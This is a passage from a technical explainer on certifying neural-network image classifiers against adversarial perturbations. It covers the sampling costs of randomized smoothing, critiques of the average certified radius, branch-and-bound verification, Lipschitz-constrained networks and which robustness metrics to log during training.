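| 0.50 | 66% | 55% | 43% | 32% | 22% | 8% |
| 1.00 | 47% | 41% | 34% | 28% | 22% | 14% |

More noise allows larger radii but hides more of the image, so accuracy at small radii falls. The zeros come from the cap on the radius, which at σ = 0.12 is about 0.46 with this sample size, so every network would have a certified accuracy of zero at 0.5.

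Papers often report certified accuracy using the best noise level for each radius. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported 49% at radius 0.5, 37% at 1, 19% at 2 and 12% at 3. No single classifier has all four accuracies. The 49% comes from a classifier with σ = 0.25 and a clean accuracy of 67%, and the 12% from one with σ = 1 and a clean accuracy of 44%.

### The cost of sampling

Certifying one image takes 100,100 runs of the base network, whether the image is easy or hard. On an RTX 2080 Ti graphics processor, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds per image for CIFAR-10 and 110 seconds for ImageNet. At that speed, the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images take about 42 hours. *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 ImageNet validation images at over 1,500 hours.

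Cohen and colleagues therefore certified only every hundredth ImageNet image, 500 in all. A certified accuracy of 49% on 500 images has a 95% margin of error of about 4.4 percentage points either way, which is much larger than the effect of false certificates.

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer samples and accept smaller radii. *Estimating the Robustness Radius for Randomized Smoothing with 100× Sample Efficiency* (Seferis, Kollias and Cheng, 2024) found that using 10 to 100 times fewer samples commonly reduces the radius by about 20% at the same confidence. In the worked example, 990 votes out of 1,000 would give a radius of about 0.49 instead of 0.57. The loss is greater for the most stable inputs, since the cap on the radius falls from 3.8σ to about 2.5σ. The effect on certified accuracy is harder to predict. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025)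 notes that the loss at a given radius depends on the model and the data, and proves a result only for the average over a range of thresholds.

Adaptive sampling uses fewer runs on easy images. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes an earlier scheme by Horváth and colleagues that tries to certify a chosen radius with 100 samples, then 1,000, then 10,000 and finally 120,000. Each attempt is allowed an error probability of α/4, which keeps the total within α. At σ = 0.25, if all 100 samples in the first attempt agree, they can certify a radius of 0.25 but not 0.5. Another approach first makes a rough estimate of p, then uses it to choose a sample size that keeps the loss of radius small.

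Other researchers train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the result of the sampling. The predictions are not certificates by themselves. In the tests in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), the predicted radius was larger than the sampled one on 19% to 23% of test images, by an average of 27% to 37%. *RRISE* adds conformal calibration, which uses held-out examples to set how much to reduce the predictions so that they are rarely too large. In its usual form, conformal calibration controls the error rate over inputs that resemble the held-out ones, so its guarantee is weaker than one that holds for each input separately.

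### Average certified radius

Many papers reduce the accuracy-radius curve to one number, the average certified radius (ACR). ACR is the mean certified radius over the test set, counting zero for every image that the classifier gets wrong or abstains on, and it equals the area under the curve. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, argue that the field should stop using ACR. Of the 13 smoothing papers they reviewed from leading conferences, ten customised the base model and claimed the best results to date. Seven of those ten based the claim on ACR without improving certified accuracy at every radius.

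The theoretical argument concerns a classifier that gives the same answer to every input. Its votes are unanimous, so its certified radius reaches the cap on every image, and it is right on every image of the class it predicts. The cap grows without limit as the number of noise samples increases, and so does the ACR of this useless classifier.

In practice, such a classifier would not beat a trained network on CIFAR-10, because its ACR grows too slowly with the number of samples. With ten equally common classes, σ = 1 and 100,000 samples, its ACR is about 0.38, while a network trained on noisy images has 0.534. It would need about 150 million samples to match the network. Even so, 0.38 is high for a classifier that is right on 10% of the images, when the network is right on 51.5%.

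With two equally common classes, the constant classifier can win at ordinary sample sizes. Sun and colleagues compare it with a classifier that has p = 0.9 for the correct class on every input, using σ = 1 and α = 0.001:

| Samples | ACR, constant answer | ACR, p = 0.9 on every input |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.565 | 0.544 |
| 100 | 0.750 | 0.756 |
| 200 | 0.913 | 0.909 |

As the sample size grows, the order changes twice, and beyond 200 the constant classifier stays ahead. A ranking by ACR can therefore depend on the sample size.

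The more practical objection is that ACR weights easy images heavily. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the radius from about 2.3σ to 3.0σ, as much as raising p from 0 to 0.76. The slope of the radius with respect to p is about 2.5σ at one half and more than 1,000σ near the cap. An image with p below one half adds nothing, so a small improvement on it leaves ACR unchanged. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that this weighting does not make p easier to raise on easy images, and they ran experiments to test whether training methods had favoured those images.

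They compared existing methods with Gaussian training, which simply trains the base network on noisy images. SmoothAdv also attacks the images during training, and CAT-RS uses different losses for easy and hard images. Their own method discards images with a low p partway through training, samples the easiest remaining ones more often, and searches for noise that makes the network fail on them. On CIFAR-10 at σ = 0.5, they found:

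| Training method | ACR | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.562 | 68.7% | 57.6% | 45.7% | 23.7% | 9.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.684 | 65.3% | 57.8% | 49.9% | 33.7% | 19.5% |
| CAT-RS | 0.757 | 62.3% | 56.8% | 50.5% | 38.5% | 27.1% |
| Sun and colleagues | 0.760 | 59.3% | 54.8% | 49.6% | 38.9% | 29.0% |

As ACR rises, clean accuracy falls by more than nine percentage points. The method that discards hard images has the highest ACR even though it stops using about a fifth of the training set. On ImageNet, a version of it achieved 85% to 97% of the best existing methods' improvement in ACR over Gaussian training.

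Sun and colleagues also report the highest ACR on CIFAR-10 at each of the three noise levels they tested, but the lead is clear only at σ = 1, where it is 0.844 against 0.815. At σ = 0.25, they report 0.564 against 0.562 for CAT-RS, but their average over three runs was 0.561. Matching the best methods is enough to support their argument, because their method was designed to neglect hard images.

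The cause of the lower clean accuracy is less clear. In separate tests of the components at σ = 0.25 and 0.5, clean accuracy stayed about the same or rose when hard images were discarded or easy ones were sampled more often, but fell by 4.6 and 2.3 points with the adversarial noise. At σ = 1, each component reduced clean accuracy.

A higher ACR reflects a real gain, because the area under the curve can grow only if certified accuracy rises at some radius. Sun and colleagues accept that newer methods have made progress at large radii, but they object that the average doesn't show the losses at small radii, which could mean, for example, that a face recognition system never learns certain difficult faces.

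They recommend reporting the best certified accuracy over all noise levels at each radius when the sample size and α are fixed. If these settings vary, they recommend publishing the distribution of p over the test set, estimated with a large sample. Anyone can then calculate certified accuracy for a smaller sample without running the network again. In their example, certifying a radius of 0.5 with σ = 1, 100 samples and α = 0.01 requires p to be at least 0.81. Their network reaches this on 31.6% of the images, which is therefore its expected certified accuracy.

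By this standard, one model is better than another only if, for every value of p from 0.5 to 1, it has at least as many images above p. Often neither model meets this condition. Gaussian training did best for p between 0.5 and about 0.65 at all three noise levels, and the newer methods did best for high p. A buyer or regulator who wants a single ranking would still have to choose a radius.

The critique appears to have no published rebuttal, but ACR remains in use. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, which appeared about a year later, treats ACR as an important quantity alongside certified accuracy.

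## Why certifying each example is too slow to repeat during training

Mao and colleagues trained their MTL-IBP network for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 in 10 hours, then spent 75 hours certifying it on the 10,000 test images. Training went through 50,000 images 160 times and averaged 4.5 milliseconds per image each time. Certification took 27 seconds per image, about 6,000 times as long. Randomised smoothing also takes many seconds per image because of its sampling.

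### Why exact verification is hard

*Reluplex* (2017) contains a proof that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete. The difficulty comes from the on-off behaviour of the neurons, which allows a network to imitate logic. Suppose that b₁, b₂ and b₃ are each 0 or 1. Then

$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - b_1 - b_2 - b_3)$$

is 1 if at least one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise, so it computes a logical "or". Pieces like this can be combined into any logical formula. A fast exact verifier could therefore decide whether a formula can be made true, which is the textbook example of a problem with no known fast algorithm. (A network's inputs vary continuously, so the construction needs extra neurons to rule out values between 0 and 1.)

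NP-completeness also explains why attacks take so much less computation than proofs. A single run of the network can confirm an adversarial example, but nobody knows how to write an equally short proof of robustness for every robust input.

If the on-off state of every ReLU is fixed, the network becomes a single linear function, and its smallest margin is easy to compute. But with k unstable neurons, there can be up to 2^k combinations of states. *Reluplex* verified networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 ReLUs each, which allows up to 2^300, or about 10^90, combinations. *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2017) explains that the method first ignores the ReLU constraints and solves the remaining linear problem, then splits a neuron into its two states only when necessary.

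Image classifiers are much larger. The seven-layer network that Mao and colleagues used has about 230,000 ReLUs on CIFAR-10. Their lower estimate for the MTL-IBP network was that 1.53% of the neurons, or about 3,500, are unstable around a typical image. The number 2^3500 has more than 1,000 digits.

*Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that a better general algorithm is unlikely, because in the worst case brute-force enumeration is essentially optimal in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. The paper concludes that practical verification has to rely on heuristics or on networks trained or designed to be easy to verify. Certified training produces such networks, and it works to a considerable extent. MN-BaB proved 6,441 test images robust for the MTL-IBP network, so it must have avoided nearly all of the possible cases.

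### One branching step

A small example shows how branch and bound avoids them. Take a margin with two ReLUs that depend on the same input:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 1) + 0.2, \qquad x \in [-1, 1].$$

The margin is 0.2 for every x up to 0, rises to 0.7 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0.2 at x = 1. The smallest margin is therefore 0.2, and the prediction is robust.

The verifier starts with a linear bound. Both neurons are unstable, so it replaces the first with a line a·x below it and the second with the upper edge of the triangle relaxation, which is (x + 1)/2. This gives

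$$m(x) \ \ge\ \left(a - \tfrac12\right)x - 0.3 .$$

The best slope, a = 1/2, gives a bound of −0.3. This is inconclusive, so the verifier has to branch. It splits on the second neuron and analyzes the neuron's two states separately.

- **Off.** Here 2x − 1 is at most 0, so x lies between −1 and 0.5. The second ReLU is zero and the margin is ReLU(x) + 0.2. With a = 0, the linear bound is 0.2, which closes the case.
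- **On.** Here x lies between 0.5 and 1, and the second ReLU equals 2x − 1. Because x is now always positive, the first neuron must be on as well. The margin is x − (2x − 1) + 0.2 = 1.2 − x, which is at least 0.2, and the case is closed.

One split proved the prediction robust, and in the "on" case it also settled the other neuron, which saved a second split. *Learning to Split* (2025) notes that finding neurons whose splits settle others speeds up verification significantly. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) points out that a well-chosen split brings the search much closer to an answer than a poor one.

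According to *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (2022), which introduced MN-BaB, the search ends as soon as the verifier finds a point with a negative margin in any of the cases. The search can therefore finish early on a vulnerable image if the verifier happens to find such a point soon, but on a robust image it has to prove that no case contains one.

### Why small margins use up the time limit

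In the example, relaxing the two neurons lowered the bound by 0.5. If the constant had been 0.6 instead of 0.2, the first bound would have been 0.1, and the verifier would have finished without branching.

Now add up 20 copies of the two-ReLU expression, each with its own input, and a single constant c. The smallest margin is c. Each copy that the verifier has not split still lowers the bound by 0.5, so after splitting s copies the bound in every case is

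$$c - \frac{20 - s}{2}.$$

The number of cases to close depends heavily on c:

| Smallest margin c | Splits needed along each branch | Cases to close |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 0 | 1 |
| 5.2 | 10 | 1,024 |
| 0.2 | 20 | 1,048,576 |

The network is equally complicated in all three rows, and the prediction is robust in all three. A loose bound is enough when the margin is large, but when the margin is small the verifier must remove nearly all of the looseness, and each further split doubles the number of cases. A verifier could treat the 20 copies one at a time because they share no inputs, but the neurons of a real network do share inputs. Images whose smallest margin is slightly negative can take just as long if the attack has missed the adversarial example.

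Running times for real networks are uneven. *Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) warns against comparing verifiers by their average time, because a strong verifier solves hard cases that a weak one gives up on, which raises its average. The paper instead plots the number of verified examples against the time allowed.

### The cost of each method

Most of the methods short of branching take a predictable amount of work. The table measures it in passes through the network.

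| Method | Work per example |
|---|---|
| Prediction | 1 forward pass |
| IBP | about 2 passes |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | about 4 passes |
| CROWN-IBP without loss fusion | 2 passes, plus a backward calculation that grows with the number of classes |
| α-CROWN | a CROWN calculation for every adjustment of the slopes |
| Mixed-integer programming | exponential in the number of binary variables, in the worst case |
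| Branch and bound | up to 2^k cases, each with its own bound |

IBP needs two passes because each neuron has two bounds. With K classes, CROWN-type methods have to bound the gap between the true class and each of the K − 1 others. Loss fusion treats the training loss as one more layer and bounds that single number directly. According to Mao and colleagues, this removes a factor equal to the number of classes from the computation, which is 10 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for Tiny ImageNet, and the original CROWN-IBP cannot scale to 200 classes. Loss fusion may give worse results, since Kaulen and colleagues left it out on CIFAR-10 because they generally got better results without it. Full CROWN, which does not borrow IBP's hidden-layer bounds, needs still more computation.

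Mao and colleagues also give formulas for the time each method takes to train on one batch. T is the time for an ordinary training step, M is the number of attack steps including restarts, K is the number of classes, and t is the part of T spent in the section of the network that TAPS bounds with IBP. The measured times are for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 on one L4 GPU, and certification covers the 10,000 test images.

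| Training method | Cost per batch | Training | Certification | Certification per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2T | 3.3 h | 36 h | 13 s |
| CROWN-IBP with loss fusion | 4T | 7.5 h | 53 h | 19 s |
| SABR | (M + 2)T | 6.7 h | 44 h | 16 s |
| MTL-IBP | (M + 2)T | 10 h | 75 h | 27 s |
| TAPS | 2t + K(M + 1)(T − t) | 31 h | 31 h | 11 s |
| STAPS | TAPS + (M + 1)T | 12.5 h | 83 h | 30 s |

The formulas give only a rough estimate of training time. CROWN-IBP took 2.25 times as long to train as IBP, close to the predicted factor of 2. SABR used eight attack steps with three restarts, so M is 24 and the predicted factor is 13, but it took only twice as long to train as IBP.

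Certification took longer than training for every method except TAPS, which runs a separate attack for each class during training. Undecided images account for only part of the certification time. The IBP network had 11 of them, which took at most 3 of its 36 hours at the limit of 1,000 seconds each. The MTL-IBP network had 328, which would take 91 hours at that limit. The reported time was 75 hours, so some of those searches must have ended early or run in parallel.

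Certification can also be much quicker than training. On Tiny ImageNet at ε = 1/255, Mao and colleagues trained their MTL-IBP network for 42 hours and certified it in 1.4 hours, or about half a second per image. On the same dataset and at the same radius, Kaulen and colleagues averaged 37 seconds per image for MTL-IBP, although they used newer H100 processors. The networks and the verifier were different, and the gap shows that running times from one study are a poor guide to those in another.

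### Certifying at every epoch

To track certified accuracy on the training images, an evaluator would have to certify all 50,000 of them after each epoch (one pass through the training set).

The best-documented example is ETH Zurich's *COLT* (2020), the method on which Xu and colleagues based their training and certification. According to its repository, certifying the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images "can take several days". If we assume three days, each image takes about 26 seconds, and the 50,000 training images would take 15 days. Xu and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network for 800 epochs. Certifying the training set after every epoch would take 12,000 days, or about 33 years, on the same hardware. Certifying only the test images after every epoch would take more than six years.

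The table repeats the calculation for other running times. The last column assumes 800 epochs for COLT and 160 for the others.

| Basis | Time per image | 10,000 test images | 50,000 training images | Every epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLT, assuming three days | 26 s | 3 days | 15 days | 33 years |
| MTL-IBP, Mao and colleagues | 27 s | 3.1 days | 16 days | 6.8 years |
| MTL-IBP, Kaulen and colleagues, 100-second limit | 7.5 s | 21 hours | 4.3 days | 1.9 years |
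| Every image reaches a 1,000-second limit | 1,000 s | 116 days | 579 days | 254 years |

These figures are based on the assumptions that training images take as long to certify as test images and that a half-trained network is as easy to certify as a finished one. Both assumptions are probably optimistic. A network usually classifies more of its training images correctly than its test images, so fewer of them drop out before the slow stages. Early in training, the network has also had little time to become easy to certify.

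The last row is an upper bound, because the verifier is not run on misclassified images or those with a known adversarial example. Some networks still come close to it. The PGD-trained network at ε = 2/255, for which the verifier proved nothing in ten attempts, resisted attacks on 7,241 test images. If the verifier used the full time limit on each of these images, the test set would take 84 days.

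More machines would shorten the wait, because each image can be certified separately. The COLT repository suggests dividing the test set between processors. A thousand copies of the original hardware would reduce the 33 years to 12 days, but wouldn't reduce the total computation.

IBP would be fast enough to run at every epoch because it adds only two passes per image, but it certified fewer than 1% of the test images for the MTL-IBP network. Xu and colleagues say they used an attack-based measure during training because certification takes so long.

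### What a shorter time limit saves

Kaulen and colleagues tested how much of the time limit is necessary. They selected ten MTL-IBP networks and eleven SABR networks for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, each with a different balance between clean and certified accuracy, and verified them with α,β-CROWN. Verification took an average of 47 seconds per image for MTL-IBP and 52 for SABR. Verifying the ten MTL-IBP networks took more than five times as long as the entire hyperparameter search that produced them.

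Kaulen and colleagues then reduced the time limit from 1,000 seconds per image to 100. The total time fell from 1,311 hours to 208 for MTL-IBP, and from 1,585 to 227 for SABR. The trade-off fronts, meaning the sets of networks that no other beats on both accuracies, stayed essentially the same. But the certified accuracies were somewhat lower, so they still recommend a long limit for final results.

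They describe the saving as "more than an order of magnitude", but the hours they report work out to a factor of 6.3 for MTL-IBP and 7.0 for SABR. The factor cannot exceed ten, because an image that used to run for 1,000 seconds now stops at 100, and an image that finished within 100 seconds saves nothing.

The two totals also show that the time was spread unevenly across images. For MTL-IBP, 84% of the original 1,311 hours was spent on images that had already run for more than 100 seconds. Each of those images lost at most 900 seconds when the limit changed and still used 100 seconds afterwards, so they made up between 4.4% and 7.5% of all the images.

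*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) mentions capping the number of branching steps or cases instead of setting a time limit, which would make the result depend less on the speed of the processor.

### Why a certificate does not carry over

Slow certification matters mainly because a certificate is a proof about one particular set of weights. Training changes the weights at every step, so a certificate doesn't stay valid for the rest of training.

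In the two-ReLU example, suppose an update changes the weight 2 to 2.3:

$$m(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2.3x - 1) + 0.2 .$$

If the original input is x = 0, its margin is still 0.2, so the prediction is still correct. At x = 1, however, the margin has fallen from 0.2 to −0.1, so the perturbation set that the verifier certified one step earlier now contains an adversarial example.

A verifier could save the splits from the old proof and try them again on the new weights. It would not have to search for good splits again, but it would have to recompute the bound in every case, and some cases might need further splits.

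The weights also change within an epoch. With batches of 128 images, Mao and colleagues updated them about 390 times per epoch, or 62,500 times in the whole run. A certified accuracy measured at the end of an epoch applies only to the weights after the last update. Certifying every batch would add 58 minutes to a training step that takes about 0.6 seconds.

### Lipschitz-constrained networks

One family of networks makes certificates almost free. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, review networks designed so that their scores cannot change faster than a known rate. A function F has Lipschitz constant L if

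$$\lVert F(x) - F(x') \rVert \ \le\ L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

for every pair of inputs. With L = 1, a change of length 0.1 to the image moves the vector of scores by at most 0.1.

The certificate follows from the margin. If the scores move by a distance d in the L2 norm, the gap between any two of them shrinks by at most √2·d, which happens when one falls and the other rises by the same amount. The prediction therefore cannot change within an L2 radius of

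$$R = \frac{\text{margin}}{\sqrt{2}\,L}.$$

Here the margin is the highest score minus the second highest. Both come from an ordinary forward pass, so certifying an image takes no more work than classifying it. With L = 1, the cat photograph's margin of 1.5 gives a certified radius of 1.06. On a CIFAR-10 image, that radius also covers every L-infinity change of up to 2/255, because such a change has length at most 0.43.

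The formula applies to almost any network, but the value of L is usually unknown. Multiplying the constants of the layers always gives an upper bound. A ReLU layer has a constant of at most 1, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which its weight matrix can stretch a vector. The product assumes that every layer stretches the perturbation as much as it can, which is usually far too pessimistic. If seven layers can each stretch by a factor of 3, the bound is 3^7 = 2,187. The cat's certified radius then shrinks to 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness level in a single colour value.

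The usual solution is to build every layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, which guarantees that L is at most 1 for the whole network. The constraint has to be enforced again after each weight update, but not for each image, because it depends only on the weights. Certified accuracy can then be measured throughout training on every image that passes through the network.

This design mainly limits the choice of network. A constrained network cannot increase its margins by scaling up its weights, as an ordinary one can, so it has to place its decision boundaries further from the images. Brau and colleagues stress that a known Lipschitz constant is not enough by itself, because the network must also learn large margins while remaining accurate. A developer also cannot expect the formula to give a useful certificate for an existing network. The standard attention layers used in transformers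 are not Lipschitz, so they would have to be modified to fit the design.

The certified radius R can also be smaller than the true distance to the decision boundary, because it is calculated as if the scores changed at the maximum rate all the way there. Brau and colleagues describe an exception called signed distance classifiers, whose score equals the distance to the boundary, so the certificate is exact. For other constrained networks, a small certified radius may mean that the boundary is close or that the bound is loose.

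## Verified error as a measure of progress during training

Developers who cannot certify thousands of images after every epoch have to track training with metrics that need less computation. One of these is verified error, a name researchers use for two different quantities. The first is an upper bound on how often a network fails, and the second is a lower bound, as long as the attack used to measure it stays within the perturbation set.

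### The two definitions

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, use "verified error rate" for the share of test examples that a verifier fails to prove robust. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, the paper that introduced CROWN-IBP, define it in the same way. It is certified error under another name:

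$$\text{certified error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[\,\underline{m}(x_i, \varepsilon) \le 0\,\big]$$

Here m̲ is the verifier's lower bound on the margin. Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver for up to ten minutes per image. If it timed out, they tried a simpler relaxation, and if that gave no answer either, they counted the image as attackable. For one MNIST network at radius 0.3, the solver timed out on 58 of the 10,000 images, so timeouts raised the verified error by at most 0.58 percentage points.

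Xu and colleagues give the same name to a quantity that they measure with an attack on the training set:

$$\text{attack-based verified error} = \frac{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat y(x_i) = y_i \ \text{ and } \ \hat y(x_i') \ne y_i\,\big]}{\sum_i \mathbb{1}\big[\,\hat y(x_i) = y_i\,\big]}$$

Here x′ is the perturbed version of x that the attack returns. The denominator is the number of correctly classified examples, so the ratio is the share of correct predictions that the attack turns into errors, and computing it doesn't require a verifier.

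If the attack searches only the perturbation set, every failure it finds is real, but it may miss others. Gowal and colleagues show a handwritten eight that withstood PGD at radius 0.1, with 200 steps and ten random restarts, so an attack-based measure would have counted it as robust. An exhaustive search still found a version within the same radius that the network classified as a two.

The measure is closely related to attack accuracy. Suppose the network classifies C of n examples correctly and the attack breaks F of those. Clean accuracy is C/n, attack-based verified error is F/C, and attack accuracy is (C − F)/n. Therefore

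**attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack-based verified error).**

The student network of Melis and colleagues has an attack-based verified error of 13.7% on test images and a certified error of 34.8%. The teacher, which was trained only against attacks, has an attack-based verified error of 18.3% and a certified error of about 100%. A reader who mistook the 18.3% for a certified error would think a verifier had proved the teacher robust on more than 80% of the test images, but the verifier did not prove it robust on any image it tried.

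Attack-based verified error can also fall because the network classifies fewer images correctly, since only correctly classified images count in the denominator. If a network classifies 80 of 100 images correctly and an attack breaks 16 of those, the error is 20%. If further training makes the network misclassify those 16 images even without an attack, the error falls to zero, while attack accuracy stays at 64% and clean accuracy drops from 80% to 64%. A fall in attack-based verified error is therefore an improvement only if clean accuracy has not fallen.

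### Where the attack searches

Xu and colleagues define x′ as a point in the perturbation set of the original image, but they do not name the attack used for their training curves. For most of the run, their training algorithm searches for damaging points at a hidden layer instead of in that set. It trains the network in stages, following COLT, and at each later stage it freezes the earlier layers and searches a relaxed region of activations. This region contains every activation that the perturbation set can produce, and usually others that no image produces.

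They interpret the falling curves as a sign that their method reduces the proportion of potential adversarial examples "in each layer". This wording suggests that the attack behind the curves moved from layer to layer along with the training. If so, some of the failures may be activations that no permitted image can produce, and the measure could overstate the true share. It could also understate that share, because the attack may miss points, so it would be neither an upper nor a lower bound.

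Error curves from different stages would not be comparable either, because the attack would search a different region at the start of each new stage, and the error could jump without any change in the weights. Comparisons within a stage are safer because the frozen layers keep each image's region nearly constant. Developers can make the whole curve comparable by running the same attack on the input throughout training, whatever the training algorithm does at hidden layers.

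### Training misclassified examples towards the wrong label

Xu and colleagues used attack-based verified error in an experiment on images that the network currently misclassifies. They argue that ordinary robust training has conflicting effects on these images. It pushes the prediction for every perturbed version of an image towards the true label. This improves both accuracy and stability if the image is already classified correctly, but if the image is misclassified, it moves the prediction away from its current class and so makes it less stable.

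One experiment tested the idea by changing the target label. Correctly classified images kept the true label, but perturbed versions of misclassified images received the label that the network had given the original. If the network classified a cat as a dog, it was trained to classify perturbed versions of that image as a dog too. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, verified error fell sharply compared with COLT, but clean accuracy collapsed.

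Xu and colleagues conclude that misclassified examples strongly affect certified robustness, but the experiment alone is weak evidence for this. The new target trains the network to keep misclassifying the images it gets wrong, and the denominator of verified error excludes misclassified images. Verified error could therefore fall just because the network misclassifies more of the difficult images. To use invented numbers, if clean accuracy fell from 80% to 50% and verified error from 20% to 8%, attack accuracy would fall from 64% to 46%. Certified accuracy would have settled the question, but Xu and colleagues don't list it for the network trained this way.

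Their final method is better supported. It keeps the true labels and adds a penalty when the class probabilities differ between the original and perturbed points. The penalty is heavier when the network gives the true class a low probability. On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, this network had a clean accuracy of 77.7% and a certified accuracy of 62.8%, compared with 80.0% and 58.6% for COLT. (COLT's certified accuracy is 59.6% in a second comparison in the paper.) Certified accuracy is measured over all the test images, so the gain cannot come from a smaller denominator. When the penalty had the same weight for every image, certified accuracy was 60.8%, so the emphasis on misclassified images accounts for about two percentage points.

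### What to log at each epoch

A developer can track a training run by its clean accuracy, attack accuracy and IBP-certified accuracy, which is the share of images that IBP certifies. Attack-based verified error can be calculated from clean accuracy and attack accuracy. Robust accuracy lies between IBP-certified accuracy and attack accuracy.

The attack should take several steps, because a one-step attack cannot reveal catastrophic overfitting. The number of steps and restarts should stay the same throughout the run, since a weaker attack would make the network look more robust.

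All three accuracies should refer to the radius at which the developer will eventually certify the network. Certified training usually begins with ε = 0 and raises it gradually, a schedule that Gowal and colleagues found necessary. If the developer measures certified accuracy at the current training radius, it equals clean accuracy at ε = 0, and the task then becomes harder from one epoch to the next as ε grows.

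Suppose IBP's lower bound on the margin of one image is 1 − kε, where k shrinks as the network learns to resist perturbations, and the final radius is 0.3.

| Epoch | Current ε | k | Bound at the current ε | Bound at ε = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.1 | 8 | 0.2 | −1.4 |
| 60 | 0.2 | 5.5 | −0.1 | −0.65 |
| 90 | 0.3 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

At the current radius, IBP certifies the image at epoch 30, fails to certify it at epoch 60 and certifies it again at epoch 90. The bound at the final radius improves throughout.

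The training loss has the same problem. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Towards Better Understanding of Training Certifiably Robust Models against Adversarial Examples*, point out that it may rise while the network is learning, because ε is growing. The loss can also change its meaning in another way. Gowal and colleagues minimise

$$\kappa\, L_{\text{clean}} + (1-\kappa)\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

and lower κ from 1 to 0.5 during training, so the loss at an early epoch consists mostly of one term and the loss at a late epoch is an equal mixture of both.

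The final training radius may not be the right one for logging verified error. Gowal and colleagues tested their MNIST network at a radius of 0.3 but trained it with radii up to 0.4, because networks trained with a larger radius generalised better. Logging at 0.4 would have understated the certified accuracy they reported at 0.3.

Batch normalisation, which rescales the values in a layer by their mean and spread, can also distort the comparison. Mao and colleagues found published training code that used one set of these statistics for the clean loss and another for the attack, so the two losses in effect came from slightly different networks. Computing all three logged accuracies with the statistics that the finished network would use avoids this problem.

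Xu and colleagues measure verified error only on training images, which cannot reveal overfitting. To detect it, a developer needs the same three accuracies on images held out of training. Using a fixed random sample of 1,000 images limits the computation. The sample's margin of error is about three percentage points, but comparisons between epochs are more precise because the images stay the same.

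### How far to trust IBP-certified accuracy

For networks trained with plain IBP, the verified error computed with IBP is usually close to what a much stronger verifier would give. Gowal and colleagues compared IBP with an exact solver on their own networks. On MNIST at ε = 0.3, the verified error was 8.21% with IBP and 8.05% with the solver. On CIFAR-10, the gap was about half a percentage point at ε = 8/255 but almost six points at ε = 2/255, where IBP gave 55.88% and the solver gave 49.98%.

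A verifier that usually gives tighter bounds than IBP can do much worse on networks trained with IBP. Zhang and colleagues trained small networks with IBP and measured the certified error of each with three incomplete verifiers. One was the convex adversarial polytope (CAP), an earlier method that replaces unstable neurons with linear bounds.

| Dataset and radius | IBP | CROWN | CAP |
|---|---|---|---|
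| MNIST, 0.1 | 5.83% | 7.05% | 8.90% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 10.68% | 65.26% | 97.77% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 58.75% | 60.83% | 62.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.34% | 82.68% | 91.44% |

IBP can give a tighter bound than CROWN, for example on the margin ReLU(z) + 0.5 with z between −1 and 1.5. IBP bounds the ReLU below by 0, so its lower bound on the margin is 0.5, which is exact. CROWN bounds the ReLU below by a line through zero. Its fixed rule chooses a slope of 1 whenever the upper end of the interval is further from zero than the lower end, as it is here. The lower bound on the margin is then z + 0.5, which falls to −0.5 at z = −1, so the certificate fails. A slope of 0 would have given the exact bound.

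Thus, neither IBP nor CROWN is the tighter verifier for every network. Both give valid certificates, so an evaluator can count an image as certified if either succeeds.

IBP-certified accuracy is most misleading for hybrid methods such as MTL-IBP. De Palma and colleagues explain that these methods rely on branch and bound after training. IBP certified fewer than 1% of the test images for the MTL-IBP network of Mao and colleagues. In a sample of 1,000 images, one would expect it to certify about six, so a change from six to nine between two epochs could easily be chance.

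A developer who adjusts the settings to raise the IBP count will tend to increase the weight on the IBP loss, which can lower both clean accuracy and the certified accuracy under a stronger verifier.

The size of the IBP loss is slightly more informative than the number of images IBP certifies. De Palma and colleagues measured this loss on networks trained only against attacks. It was lower after training with more attack steps. At larger radii, it rose for a one-step method prone to catastrophic overfitting but fell for PGD. The IBP loss may therefore help detect training problems even when IBP certifies hardly any images, although De Palma and colleagues did not test it for this purpose.

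### Overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A network overfits when it keeps improving on the training images without improving on new ones. In the log, attack accuracy rises on the training sample while it stays flat or falls on the held-out sample. Mao and colleagues often found strong overfitting in networks trained with published settings. To reduce it, they added an L1 penalty, based on the sum of the absolute values of the weights, to the loss and searched for a penalty strength at which training and validation performance roughly matched.

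Developers can also save the weights at several epochs and keep the best checkpoint, ideally the one with the highest certified accuracy on held-out images. For plain IBP training, IBP-certified accuracy is a reasonable substitute.

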